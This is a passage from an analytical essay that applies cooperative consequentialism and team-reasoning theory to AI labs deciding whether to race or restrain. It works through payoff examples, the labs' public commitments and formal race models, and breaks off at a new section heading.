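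The three-lab example supports Sobel's claim about individual acts, since on either theory A should restrain if at least one rival will, and should otherwise race. The theories differ only when we consider several agents together. If all three labs race, they can all satisfy act consequentialism, but they can all satisfy cooperative utilitarianism only by restraining. Sobel accepts this kind of difference, and suggests that a utilitarian God might therefore prefer cooperative utilitarianism as a law for his subjects, depending on the problems and drawbacks of putting it into practice.

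Before acting, a lab that is a best responder and expects its rivals to race has no reason to ask whether they are willing to restrain themselves, except to improve its forecast or to influence them. A cooperator has to ask, and if two labs both ask, they may discover that they could move from 5 to 7. An act consequentialist could answer that asking has good expected consequences, so a best responder already has reason to ask. This is often true, but it depends on the case. On Regan's theory, by contrast, a lab that never asks and wrongly assumes that its rivals are unwilling has failed to do what morality requires.

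Sobel also argues that, on one reading of PropAU and PropCOP, no theory can have both. In the earlier case, the outcome is worth 4 if exactly one agent pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. If neither is going to push, each should push, since this would raise the value from 0 to 4. But if both did what they should do given that neither is going to push, the value would be only 3. Any theory with PropAU leads to this result. It does not refute Regan, because the instructions depend on neither agent pushing, which is no longer true once both push. Sobel accepts that Regan's theory has both properties if they are read as being about what would happen if everybody really satisfied the theory.

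Another objection is that two followers of the theory could settle on the worse of two stable patterns. Sobel says they could come to have "unfortunately convergent true beliefs about each other" as easily as fortunate ones, for example by guessing correctly, or by telling each other what they intended and being believed. Two labs might each announce that they were going to race, and each would be right to believe the other. Regan can reply that if both were willing to restrain, each was right about what the other would do but wrong about what it was willing to do. At least one of them therefore made a mistake and did not satisfy the theory. This reply seems correct as a defense of the theory, but the labs still end up with an outcome worth 6.

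There may be a simpler way to combine the two properties. Sobel reports that Earl Conee, in another review, described a theory that applies the act-consequentialist standard to every group of agents as well as to every individual. This theory is close to Parfit's view that a group can act wrongly when none of its members does, and it does not need P. Its disadvantage is that a pair of labs has no board or chief executive to carry out the pair's obligations, whereas each lab can use Regan's five steps to decide what to do as a member of the pair.

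Parfit read Regan's manuscript for the publisher and gave him many pages of criticism. In his 1988 draft, he judged the finished theory over-complicated and a partial failure. It is complicated, but the theorem shows that an adaptable theory cannot be as simple as a rule about acts. The guarantee also covers only agents who make no relevant mistakes. Three well-meaning labs that each underestimate the others' willingness to cooperate could all try to follow the theory, conclude that they had no one to cooperate with, and race.

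## Acting as part of a group when its membership is uncertain

Regan's guarantee covers only agents who correctly identify one another, and a real lab can usually only estimate the probability that a given rival is willing to cooperate. Several later theories address Regan's question of what willing agents should do together without assuming that these agents know who the others are.

### Team reasoning

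The economist Michael Bacharach developed the best known of these theories in a 1999 article and in *Beyond Individual Choice*, a book he left unfinished at his death. On his definition, which the lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* quote, a person who team reasons first asks which of the joint patterns open to her team would be best, and then carries out the act that this pattern assigns to her. Bacharach (1999) treated individual reasoning as team reasoning in a team of one.

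The theory starts from a puzzle that game theorists call Hi-Lo, which is Whiff and Poof's choice with "high" and "low" in place of pushing and not pushing. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, point out that standard game theory does not imply that even perfectly rational players should choose "high". Like act consequentialism, it implies only that each should match the other. Yet people find the choice easy. In an unpublished experiment by Nicholas Bardsley, 54 of 56 Dutch students chose "high" when it paid ten times as much as "low", and the same number did so when it paid only a ninth more. Gold and Sugden's explanation is that people can ask "What should we do?" as well as "What should I do?"

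Caring about the group does not by itself produce this change of question. Gold and Sugden imagine a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 10 and the other player 0. Suppose both players instead care only about their average score. The outcomes are then worth 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one does. The players now face a game like Hi-Lo, in which each should still defect if she expects the other to.

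When all the members of a group know that they are all team reasoners, each does her part in the best pattern of actions. Gold and Sugden class Regan's theory as "restricted" team reasoning, which covers cases where the team reasoners know that certain other people are not team reasoners. Bacharach's "circumspect" version covers cases where they know only how likely each person is to be one.

### The threshold for the group

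In the circumspect version, each member of the group is a team reasoner with probability *w*, independently of the others. A *protocol* assigns an act to each member, who performs it only if she is a team reasoner. The team reasoners choose the protocol with the highest expected value for the whole group, given what everyone else will do.

In the three-lab example, suppose that any lab that doesn't team reason races. If the protocol assigns restraint to all three labs, its expected value is

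10*w*³ + 21*w*²(1 − *w*) + 6*w*(1 − *w*)² + 5(1 − *w*)³ = 5 − 9*w* + 24*w*² − 10*w*³.

If the protocol assigns racing to all three, the value is 5. Restraint is therefore the better protocol only when *w* is above about 0.47. Protocols that assign restraint to only one or two labs are never the best.

The threshold is much lower for a single lab. If A expects its rivals to restrain whenever they are team reasoners, then each restrains with probability *w*, and A does best to restrain once *w* is above about 0.22, as in the earlier best-response calculation. Between 0.22 and 0.47, a team reasoner that expects the others to follow the restraint protocol does best to follow it too, even though it is the worse protocol. At *w* = 0.3, for example, such a lab can expect 4.82 from restraining and 3.92 from racing. But before anyone knows which labs are team reasoners, the restraint protocol is worth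 only 4.19, while the value would be 5 for certain if all the team reasoners raced.

The thresholds differ because A, when it decides alone, takes the conduct of the other team reasoners as given. If one of them is already restraining, A can raise the value from 2 to 7 by joining it, but the group could have avoided the 2 by choosing the other protocol. Team reasoning therefore does not always favour restraint. At *w* = 0.3, willing labs that follow it would race, while best responders who expected restraint from one another would restrain and do worse on average.

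With two labs the gap is even wider. In the two-lab example (10 if both restrain, 6 if both race, 0 otherwise), Gold and Sugden's two-player formula gives a minimum *w* of 0.75, twice the best-response threshold of 3/8. The group threshold is twice the individual one in every symmetric two-agent case where a lone cooperator makes things worse.

A lab could object that the three-lab formula leaves out the lab's knowledge that it is itself a team reasoner. In Pacuit and Roy's (2010) *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, lecture slides that state Bacharach's theory formally, each agent revises its probabilities based on the team it belongs to. If A is certain that it is a team reasoner, it expects 2 + 10*w* − 2*w*² from the restraint protocol, which is more than 5 when *w* is above about 0.32. At *w* = 0.4, A would expect 5.68, compared with 4.60 before anyone knew which labs were team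 reasoners.

Both figures can be correct. In 1,000 cases with *w* = 0.4, on average all three labs are team reasoners in 64, two are in 288, one is in 432 and none is in 216. Compared with racing, the restraint protocol gains 5 in each case with three team reasoners and 2 in each case with two, but loses 3 in each case with one, for a total loss of 400. The team reasoners still see a gain on average, because three labs count each gain of 5 while only one lab counts each loss of 3. For a policy that labs adopt in advance, 0.47 seems the right threshold, since it gives the best results overall.

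### What *w* stands for

In Bacharach's theory, whether a person reasons as a member of a team depends on how she frames the situation, meaning which concepts she uses to think about it, and is not something she chooses. He compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit, since a player may see either a problem "for me" or a problem "for us". Gold and Sugden report that between 40 and 50 per cent of people typically cooperate when they play the game once, anonymously and for money, and Bacharach explained the split by these two ways of seeing it. For instance, a player who is struck by the thought that the other could double-cross her may not see a shared problem.

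Under Regan's theory, everyone ought to be ready to cooperate. Bacharach's theory covers only what is rational for people who think as part of a group, not whether anyone ought to think that way. It is also about individual minds, whereas a company reaches decisions through executives and a board who may see the situation differently. For labs, then, *w* is probably best understood as the chance that a company would do its part in a joint plan. In his notes, Bacharach suggested that one person can change how another sees a situation just by asking something like "Would you like to dance?", and a public proposal from one lab could raise *w* in a similar way.

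The threshold of 0.47 also depends on each lab's willingness being independent of the others'. Suppose instead that a single event, such as a serious accident, determined whether all three labs were willing or none were. The restraint protocol would then be worth 10*w* + 5(1 − *w*), which is better than a full race at any *w* above zero, because no lab would ever restrain alone. Pacuit and Roy's formal version can represent this dependence because it gives a probability to every combination of team memberships.

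A more troubling assumption is that everyone starts from the same probabilities. If A puts *w* at 0.5 and B puts it at 0.4, then A restrains and B races, even though both are team reasoners who have calculated correctly. If C races as well, the outcome is worth 2. Labs that wanted to act on Bacharach's theory would therefore need to agree on an estimate, or at least know that their estimates all fell on the same side of the threshold.

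### What it is worth to know who is willing

If the willing labs could identify one another before acting, they would exercise restraint only when there were at least two of them. A single willing lab would race, for a value of 5 instead of 2. The table compares this with the two protocols available to labs that cannot identify one another.

| *w* | All race | Team reasoners restrain without knowing who the others are | Team reasoners restrain only if they identify at least one other |
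|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.08 | 5.23 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 4.19 | 5.51 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.25 | 6.375 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 7.03 | 7.60 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.05 | 9.13 |

At *w* = 0.5, restraint without identification is only 0.25 units better than a full race, and identification adds another 1.125 units. This gain comes from the three cases out of eight in which exactly one lab is willing, where identification saves 3 units each time. The labs should find out who is willing before they act if doing so would cause less than 1.125 units of harm, for instance through delay or leaked methods.

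Identification adds the most, about 1.2, when *w* is close to the group threshold of 0.47. At *w* = 0.9 it adds only 0.08, because a willing lab is very unlikely to be the only one. It also adds little when *w* is very low, because there is usually no other willing lab to find. But even at *w* = 0.3, where willing labs should otherwise race, identification means they should restrain whenever two of them find each other.

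A conditional treaty could produce the same result without a separate investigation. Gold and Sugden describe a treaty that binds the countries that have ratified it, but only once a certain number have done so. If each willing lab signed a pledge that took effect at the second signature, no lab would restrain itself alone, and the expected value at *w* = 0.5 would again be 6.375. This assumes that unwilling labs don't sign and that the labs that sign keep their word.

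Gold and Sugden use the treaty to explain Sugden's own version of team reasoning, in which a person commits to doing her part but acts on that commitment only if she has reason to believe that others have made it too. This protects her from people who would take advantage of her, but it can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose lone restraint were worth 6 instead of 2. Under Bacharach's theory, a willing lab should restrain however low *w* was, because each additional lab that restrained would improve the outcome. Under Sugden's version, the lab would not have to restrain without assurance about the others, so the value could stay at 5.

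### Whether the others need to be willing

So far, what a lab should do has depended on how likely the others are to join in. In *Reasons, patterns, and cooperation*, Christopher Woodard argues that an agent can have a reason to do its part even when the others are wholly unwilling to do theirs. He calls this a *pattern-based reason*, which he defines as one that derives from the good or bad consequences of a pattern of which the act is merely a part (quoted in Lawlor's 2009 review of the book). Lab A would then have some reason to restrain itself simply because it would be good if all three labs did, even if A's restraint made the others no more likely to do so.

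COP also ignores whether the others are willing, but it treats the best pattern as decisive. For Woodard, a lab also has ordinary reasons based on the consequences of its own act, which can outweigh the pattern-based reason. He thinks people insist on willingness because they assume an agent must reason either as an individual or as a member of one group. If both kinds of reason count at once, the harm of restraining alone is enough to explain why A should not be reckless.

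How much this changes depends on the weight of the pattern-based reason. Suppose it counts for 1 unit in favour of restraint. If B and C are certain to race, A should still race, because restraining alone would lose 3 units. But if A is uncertain whether they will race, the extra unit lowers the best-response threshold from about 0.22 to about 0.14. If the reason counted for more than 3 units, A should restrain even if it were certain to be the only one.

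*Pattern-Based Reasons and Disaster* (2023) argues that, on one plausible way of weighing them, pattern-based reasons can lead to disastrous results, whether the patterns are hypothetical or actually being carried out. Suppose that a pattern-based reason weighs a fifth as much as the gain the pattern would bring. In the original example, joint restraint would gain 5 over a full race, so the reason would weigh 1. If joint restraint were worth 1,005 instead of 10, the reason would weigh 200, and A should restrain alone even if that lowered the value from 5 to −100. The article proposes a different account of how much these reasons weigh.

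Woodard's 2017 article *Three conceptions of group-based reasons* returns to the question of which groups can provide reasons. On the view he calls *agency-first*, the group must be an agent, or be one if it acted, so three rival labs that make no joint decisions might provide no reason at all. On the *behaviour-first* view, a group can provide reasons only if the other members would play their parts, whatever their motives. Woodard defends a *powers-first* view, on which it matters whether the members have the relevant powers. By that standard, three labs that are each able to exercise restraint could already provide a reason for each to do so. A lab could recognise this reason without knowing *w*, but would need to know *w* to judge whether the reason was strong enough to act on.

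### Being ready to cooperate

In *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, Felix Pinkert (2015) keeps act consequentialism's account of right action and adds a requirement about what agents should be like. In his main example, the Two Factories, Ann and Ben each run a factory employing 100 people on a river that supports 100 fishermen. If both factories pollute, the fishermen lose their livelihoods and 200 people keep theirs. If both produce cleanly, all 300 keep theirs. If only one produces cleanly, it goes out of business while the other still kills the fish, and only 100 keep theirs. Ann and Ben would each pollute regardless of what the other did, and both know this, so neither could have improved the outcome alone.

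Pinkert thinks that when a group needlessly falls short of the best outcome, there must be something morally objectionable about at least one of its members. He doubts that Parfit can explain this by saying that the group acted wrongly. If Ann were ready to produce cleanly and Ben were not, the pair would still have acted wrongly, but it would be unfair to count this against Ann. Pinkert therefore requires each agent to do the best act in the actual situation, and also to be someone who *would* do the best act whatever combination of acts the others performed. He calls this *modally robust act consequentialism*.

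If B and C are racing, A may race too, but it must be a lab that would hold back if either of them did. A lab that would race regardless is at fault even when racing is its best option. If all three labs meet this requirement and can see one another's choices, they cannot all keep racing. A's restraint would lead B and C to hold back too, so A would be wrong to keep racing.

Pinkert proves that this works for any number of agents who know all the relevant facts and would still know them if others acted differently. The proof begins with two agents, Ann and Ben, who fall short of the best outcome. At least one of them, say Ann, could have taken a different action that belongs to a best pattern. If that would have improved the outcome, she acted wrongly. If not, Ben would have failed to complete the pattern, so he is not the kind of agent the theory requires. For a larger group, Pinkert supposes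 that one agent had done her part, then applies the result for the smaller group to everyone else.

A lab that doesn't know whether its rivals are ready to follow takes a risk by going first. Suppose each of its two rivals would follow with probability *w*, independently of the other, and would otherwise race. Going first is worth 2 + 10*w* − 2*w*², which is also what the restraint protocol is worth to a lab that knows it is a team reasoner. Going first is better than a continuing race when *w* is above about 0.32.

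The requirement cannot help if everyone chooses at the same time. Ann cannot respond to an act she can't see, so Pinkert uses expected value instead, which allows both owners to pollute if each thinks the other has at most a 1/3 chance of producing cleanly. He argues that Regan's theory does no better in such cases, because cooperators can identify one another only if they could communicate beforehand. This seems too strong, since Regan allows agents to cooperate without talking if each is right to trust the other. But Regan doesn't explain how agents with no contact would acquire that trust.

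Being ready to cooperate achieves little if nobody knows about it. Pinkert therefore suggests a further requirement to make one's readiness known, though he admits that he has not justified it. His example is a dealer deciding whether to sell weapons to a warlord who could easily buy them elsewhere. She could sign a contract not to sell if enough other dealers signed too, or refuse to sell to show the others that she would join them. A lab could likewise hold back a model to show that it was ready for joint restraint, even if this did no direct good. Pinkert accepts that such a signal may not be worth sending if the others are not interested.

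### Whether the probabilities do all the work

These theories differ in how much of consequentialism they keep. Bacharach's ranks protocols only by their expected results. Provided that the other team reasoners follow the best protocol, it never requires a lab to do less good than it could, because any departure that did more good would already be part of that protocol. Woodard's theory still bases reasons on good consequences, but it may imply that a lab should do something the lab knows will make the outcome worse. Pinkert keeps the act-consequentialist account of right action and says that his extra requirement is one of virtue. If Ben is going to pollute anyway, Ann's willingness to stop doesn't make the world better, but Pinkert thinks that an agent who really cared about people's livelihoods would be willing.

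An act consequentialist could reply that a lab needs none of this. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, accepts that consequentialism condemns an act only when it makes a difference. According to Pinkert, he relies on expected consequences when agents don't know whether their acts will make a difference. On this view, learning that its rivals are team reasoners gives A a better forecast of what they will do.

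A best responder needs the probability that its rival will restrain, but *w* is only the probability that the rival is willing, so A must also know what a willing rival will do. Suppose *w* is 0.5. If A expects willing rivals to restrain, its expected payoff is 6.5 from restraining and 4 from racing. If it expects them to race, its expected payoff is 2 from restraining and 5 from racing. Both expectations are consistent with the same *w*, and either will come true if the willing labs share it. They can use team reasoning to choose between the two, by asking which protocol is better for the group.

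The act consequentialist can answer that evidence may settle the question instead. Someone who knew the results of Bardsley's experiment would expect the other player to choose "high" and would choose it too, without using team reasoning herself. But she would be relying on players who chose "high" for some reason other than such evidence.

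## Whether the labs want the same outcome

Labs that are willing to cooperate can choose the better pattern of action for the group only if they agree on which pattern is better. Regan's cooperators agree by definition, because they all aim to produce the best results. Real labs compete for customers, staff and investment, and each may also think the world would be better if it led the field.

The three-lab example can include this if each lab adds a bonus *b* to the value of any outcome in which it races while at least one rival restrains. The bonus stands for whatever the lab thinks it gains by pulling ahead and, like the other numbers, is illustrative. There is no bonus when all three labs race, because none of them pulls ahead.

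| Other labs that restrain | Score for restraining | Score for racing | Racing, *b* = 2 | Racing, *b* = 4 | Racing, *b* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 + *b* | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 + *b* | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With *b* = 2, the labs still face a coordination problem. All three rank "all restrain" highest, and each does best by restraining if at least one rival does. But they need more confidence in each other than they would without the bonus. If each rival restrains independently with probability *p*, restraint is the better choice when *p* is above about 0.32, up from 0.22.

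With *b* = 4, a lab whose rivals both restrain does better by racing (11 against 10), so "all restrain" is no longer stable. If only one rival restrains, the lab does better by joining it (7 against 6). The stable outcomes are "all race" and "two restrain, one races". Each lab would rather be the one that races, so each has a reason to convince the others that it will never restrain. Trust can do harm, because a lab that is sure both rivals will restrain will race. Restraint is the better choice only if the lab thinks it more likely than not that exactly one rival will restrain.

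When *b* = 6, each lab does best by racing, whatever the others do. If all of them race, each scores 5, although each would have scored 10 if all had shown restraint, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Joint restraint is unstable when *b* is above 3, and a lab always does better by racing when *b* is above 5. "All race" is stable at every value of *b*, including zero.

### What the theories tell a lab to do

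If the bonus is profit, it does not make the world better, so under act consequentialism a lab should ignore its own bonus. But it still has to predict how its rivals will respond to theirs. Suppose that A cares only about impartial value and openly restrains itself before B and C decide, and that B and C then settle into a stable outcome.

| Bonus for B and C | What B and C do | Impartial value |
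|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both restrain | 10 |
| 4 | One restrains and one races | 7 |
| 6 | Both race | 2 |

If the alternative is a full race, worth 5, A should restrain first when its rivals' bonus is 2 or 4, but not when it is 6. The same follows from Regan's theory, with A as the only cooperator. Under COP, A should restrain even when the bonus is 6.

B and C are still not cooperators in Regan's sense when *b* = 2, since they restrain themselves out of self-interest. A lab with a bonus of 4 also doesn't meet Pinkert's requirement that it be ready to do its part, because it would restrain itself alongside one rival but not alongside two.

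Team reasoning doesn't require impartial aims. With *b* = 6, the labs' scores add up to 30 if all restrain, 27 if one races and 15 if all race. Team reasoners who are sure the others will do their part would therefore restrain, and this holds until *b* exceeds 9. But a board that answers to its own shareholders has little reason to maximise a total that includes its rivals' scores.

Labs that won't reason as a team could still agree to fine any lab that races. With *b* = 6, a fine of slightly more than 3 would make restraint each lab's best choice, whatever any other lab does. Even purely selfish labs should welcome the fine, because each would then score 10 instead of 5.

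### Disagreeing about values or about risk

The bonus can come from sincere belief rather than greed. A may believe that the world is better off with A in the lead, while B believes the same about B. Both would then be pursuing what they take to be impartial value, but they could end up in the same race as two labs that wanted only money.

Labs can also disagree about restraint itself. Suppose three labs all value advanced AI at 100 if it arrives without a catastrophe and at 0 if there is one. Joint restraint would remove the risk but delay the benefits.

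| Lab | Risk if all race | Cost of delay | Value of racing | Value of joint restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5 | 80 | 95 |
| B | 2% | 5 | 98 | 95 |
| C | 20% | 30 | 80 | 70 |

A and B have the same values but disagree about the risk. C accepts A's estimate of the risk but gives much more weight to the people who would die of curable diseases during the delay. Both B and C prefer to race.

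Either disagreement can remove a lab from Regan's class of cooperators. If A is right about the risk, B means well but misunderstands the situation, and A has to treat B's conduct as given. C understands the situation but values different outcomes. Regan takes no view on which consequences are good, so his theory cannot settle the dispute between A and C. If each applied the theory using its own values, each would conclude that the other was unwilling to cooperate.

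The two disagreements need different remedies. Better evidence about the risk, such as a serious accident, might persuade B but not C, who might instead accept a pause that exempted medical research.

Some opposition to pacing is about values. According to the Los Angeles Times, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that under Amodei's plan a handful of powerful labs in one country would decide how fast the technology advances. Gomez's complaint is about who should hold power, so stronger evidence of catastrophic risk might not resolve it.

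### What the labs say they want

In its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A lab that meant this would get no bonus from beating such a rival. But OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious and close enough to success, which weakened the promise.

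The promise may no longer stand. OpenAI's website still carried the Charter in June 2026, but in April *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had set out the company's commitments without including the promise, explaining its omission or mentioning the Charter. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. *Our principles* does say that OpenAI expects periods in which it will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is closer to joint restraint than the old promise was, but OpenAI does not specify what would trigger such a period or commit to stopping.

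OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had presented the Charter promise as one of several checks on the company's incentives. The others included a cap on shareholders' returns, meant to keep the company from taking catastrophic risks for unlimited profit, and a non-profit board that could override commercial interests. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured into a for-profit business. The restructuring probably matters more than the change of wording, which is weak evidence about what a company will do.

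Labs also give public-spirited reasons for wanting to lead. The Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. Amodei makes a similar argument about the influence of a leading company. OpenAI and Anthropic could both be right that influence requires being near the front. But only one of them can lead, so even if both are sincere, each has a bonus for beating the other.

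Investors add to the pressure. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that pacing would be worth the sacrifice. Postponing a listing is some evidence that he means it, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than letting a rival take the lead.

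### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. All three authors were at OpenAI, and the industry was much smaller then. Each factor corresponds to a number in the three-lab example.

| Factor | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| High trust | A high chance that each rival restrains |
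| Shared upside | A high value when all restrain (10) |
| Low exposure | Little loss from restraining alone (2 instead of 5) |
| Low advantage | A small bonus *b* |
| Shared downside | A low value when all race (5) |

Askell and colleagues mostly assumed that companies want only profit. They did not believe this, but wanted to analyse a worst case, and they warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They also assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that it might bring none. Later entrants to a market can often copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that were true of AI, *b* would be small, and labs would have less reason to race.

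A later experiment supports the emphasis on trust. In the game, as described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose each round between a safe step and an unsafe one. The unsafe step brings 50 per cent more progress and avoids a cost, but increases the company's risk of a setback. The company that is ahead after a hidden number of rounds wins a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players were much more likely to choose the unsafe step if their rival had just done so. They played somewhat more safely when the maximum risk was highest, but the regressions showed no statistically clear effect of risk.

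The experiment provides little evidence about shared downside, because a setback hit only the company that was ahead. Its results do suggest that people respond more readily to a rival's unsafe conduct than to a stated risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that these work in the long term. It also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals, so companies that act cautiously remain highly exposed.

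### Models of the race

Formal models let researchers vary one factor at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential example, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

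A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The number *e*, called enmity, plays much the same role as the bonus *b*. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster in equilibrium is

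1 − *μ*/(*en*),

where *n* is the number of teams, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity therefore both raise the risk. If *e* is 0, every team chooses full safety. The table uses the model's formulas with *μ* = 1.5.

| | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
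| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In this model, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a specific reason to cut safety. Identifying labs that are willing to hold back is still valuable, because the model only covers information about who is ahead. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

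The model assumes a single finish line and lets each team choose its safety level only once. Askell and colleagues thought the race might have no end, with companies constantly trying to stay ahead. The model's enmity parameter also covers both greed and a sincere belief that a rival would use AI badly.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three businesses. Gan separates two reasons why the labs race. They are competing for the prize, and each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, because the rest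 falls on its rivals.

| | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs, chosen to maximise their joint value | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest thus achieves most of what a common rule would. If labs instead counted all the danger they added but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33 per cent. Competing for the prize and ignoring some of the danger reinforce each other, so the share of the risk due to the contest depends on which cause one removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule.

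These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's worked example, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. This requires a strong contest, because nothing else in the model could make labs race that fast. The effect of changing the contest's strength is more informative. If the contest were half as decisive, the risk under racing would fall from 75 to 49 per cent, which supports the claim that low advantage helps cooperation.

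The number of labs matters here too, with the risk rising from 53 per cent with two labs to 81 per cent with four or five. Requiring every lab to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 per cent, would reduce the risk only to about 54 per cent, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster.

### Whether a shared catastrophe aligns the labs

Some researchers argue that labs have the same aim after all, because they all fear a catastrophe that would harm every one of them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) make this argument about states. Both argue that racing is so dangerous, even for the winner, that each side would prefer joint restraint to racing alone. In *Against racing to AGI*, joint restraint is worth 5 to each side and racing alone is worth 3. There are still two stable outcomes, both sides holding back and both racing,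 as in the three-lab example with a small bonus.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Similarly, joint restraint in the three-lab example is stable as long as a lab's bonus is less than the 3 units of value it would destroy by racing.

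Two firms that care only about profit might hold back to avoid a disaster that would end their profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both firms risk such a disaster whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races, so a permanent race is not stable. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back are both stable. The firms would prefer that both hold back, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down itself.

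This middle range is wider when each firm's progress reduces the other's profits more. If progress raises a firm's own profits at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, the range runs from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, it runs from 0.5 to 1. If *β* were close to zero, the range would almost disappear. So firms can fear the disaster enough to prefer joint pacing and still race, because each gains at the other's expense by being ahead.

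Others doubt that fear of catastrophe would restrain anyone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that speeding up is best whatever competitors do, since the first developer may capture the whole market and a developer that holds back while rivals speed up becomes obsolete. In the example, this corresponds to a bonus above 5. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

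Tan goes further and argues that the size of a shared catastrophe makes no difference to a race already under way. A player that waits will suffer just as much if its rival causes the catastrophe. The loss therefore cancels out when the player compares racing with waiting, which leaves only the prize for being first. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe systems and having the winner share the prize.

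The cancellation depends on assuming that one lab's restraint does not make the catastrophe less likely. Suppose the catastrophe were worse than the three labs had thought, so that a full race was worth 1 instead of 5. If one lab's restraint would prevent it, lone restraint would still be worth 2, and each lab in a full race should stop. But if the other two labs would cause it just as surely without the third, lone restraint would also lose 4 units, falling to −2, and racing would still be better by 3. A larger loss therefore gives a lab more reason to hold back only if the lab thinks its own conduct affects the odds.

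The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tan says they differ because Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race in progress. The bonus example supports this, since a shared aim is not enough to get labs out of a race. A small bonus matters instead because it would keep any lab from wanting to start again if they all managed to stop together.

Companies may have less reason than states to fear the loss. In Gan's model, a lab counts only the value of its own business, not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account. Executives and staff presumably care about their own and their families' lives as well as the share price, so these models probably understate how much a lab fears a catastrophe it takes seriously. But lab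 B in the earlier example puts the risk at 2 per cent, so B sees joint restraint as giving up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2.

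## Which labs are willing, and how the others could know

A lab that would gain from joint restraint must find out which rivals would join it, which is the second of Regan's five steps. Willing labs that can identify one another avoid the outcome worth 2, in which one of them restrains alone. Most of the evidence available to an outsider comes from the public record of 2026. A lab's statements and actions can be evidence that it meets any of Regan's conditions for a cooperator: willingness, understanding, and correct beliefs about who else is willing.

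### From Davos to the employees' statement

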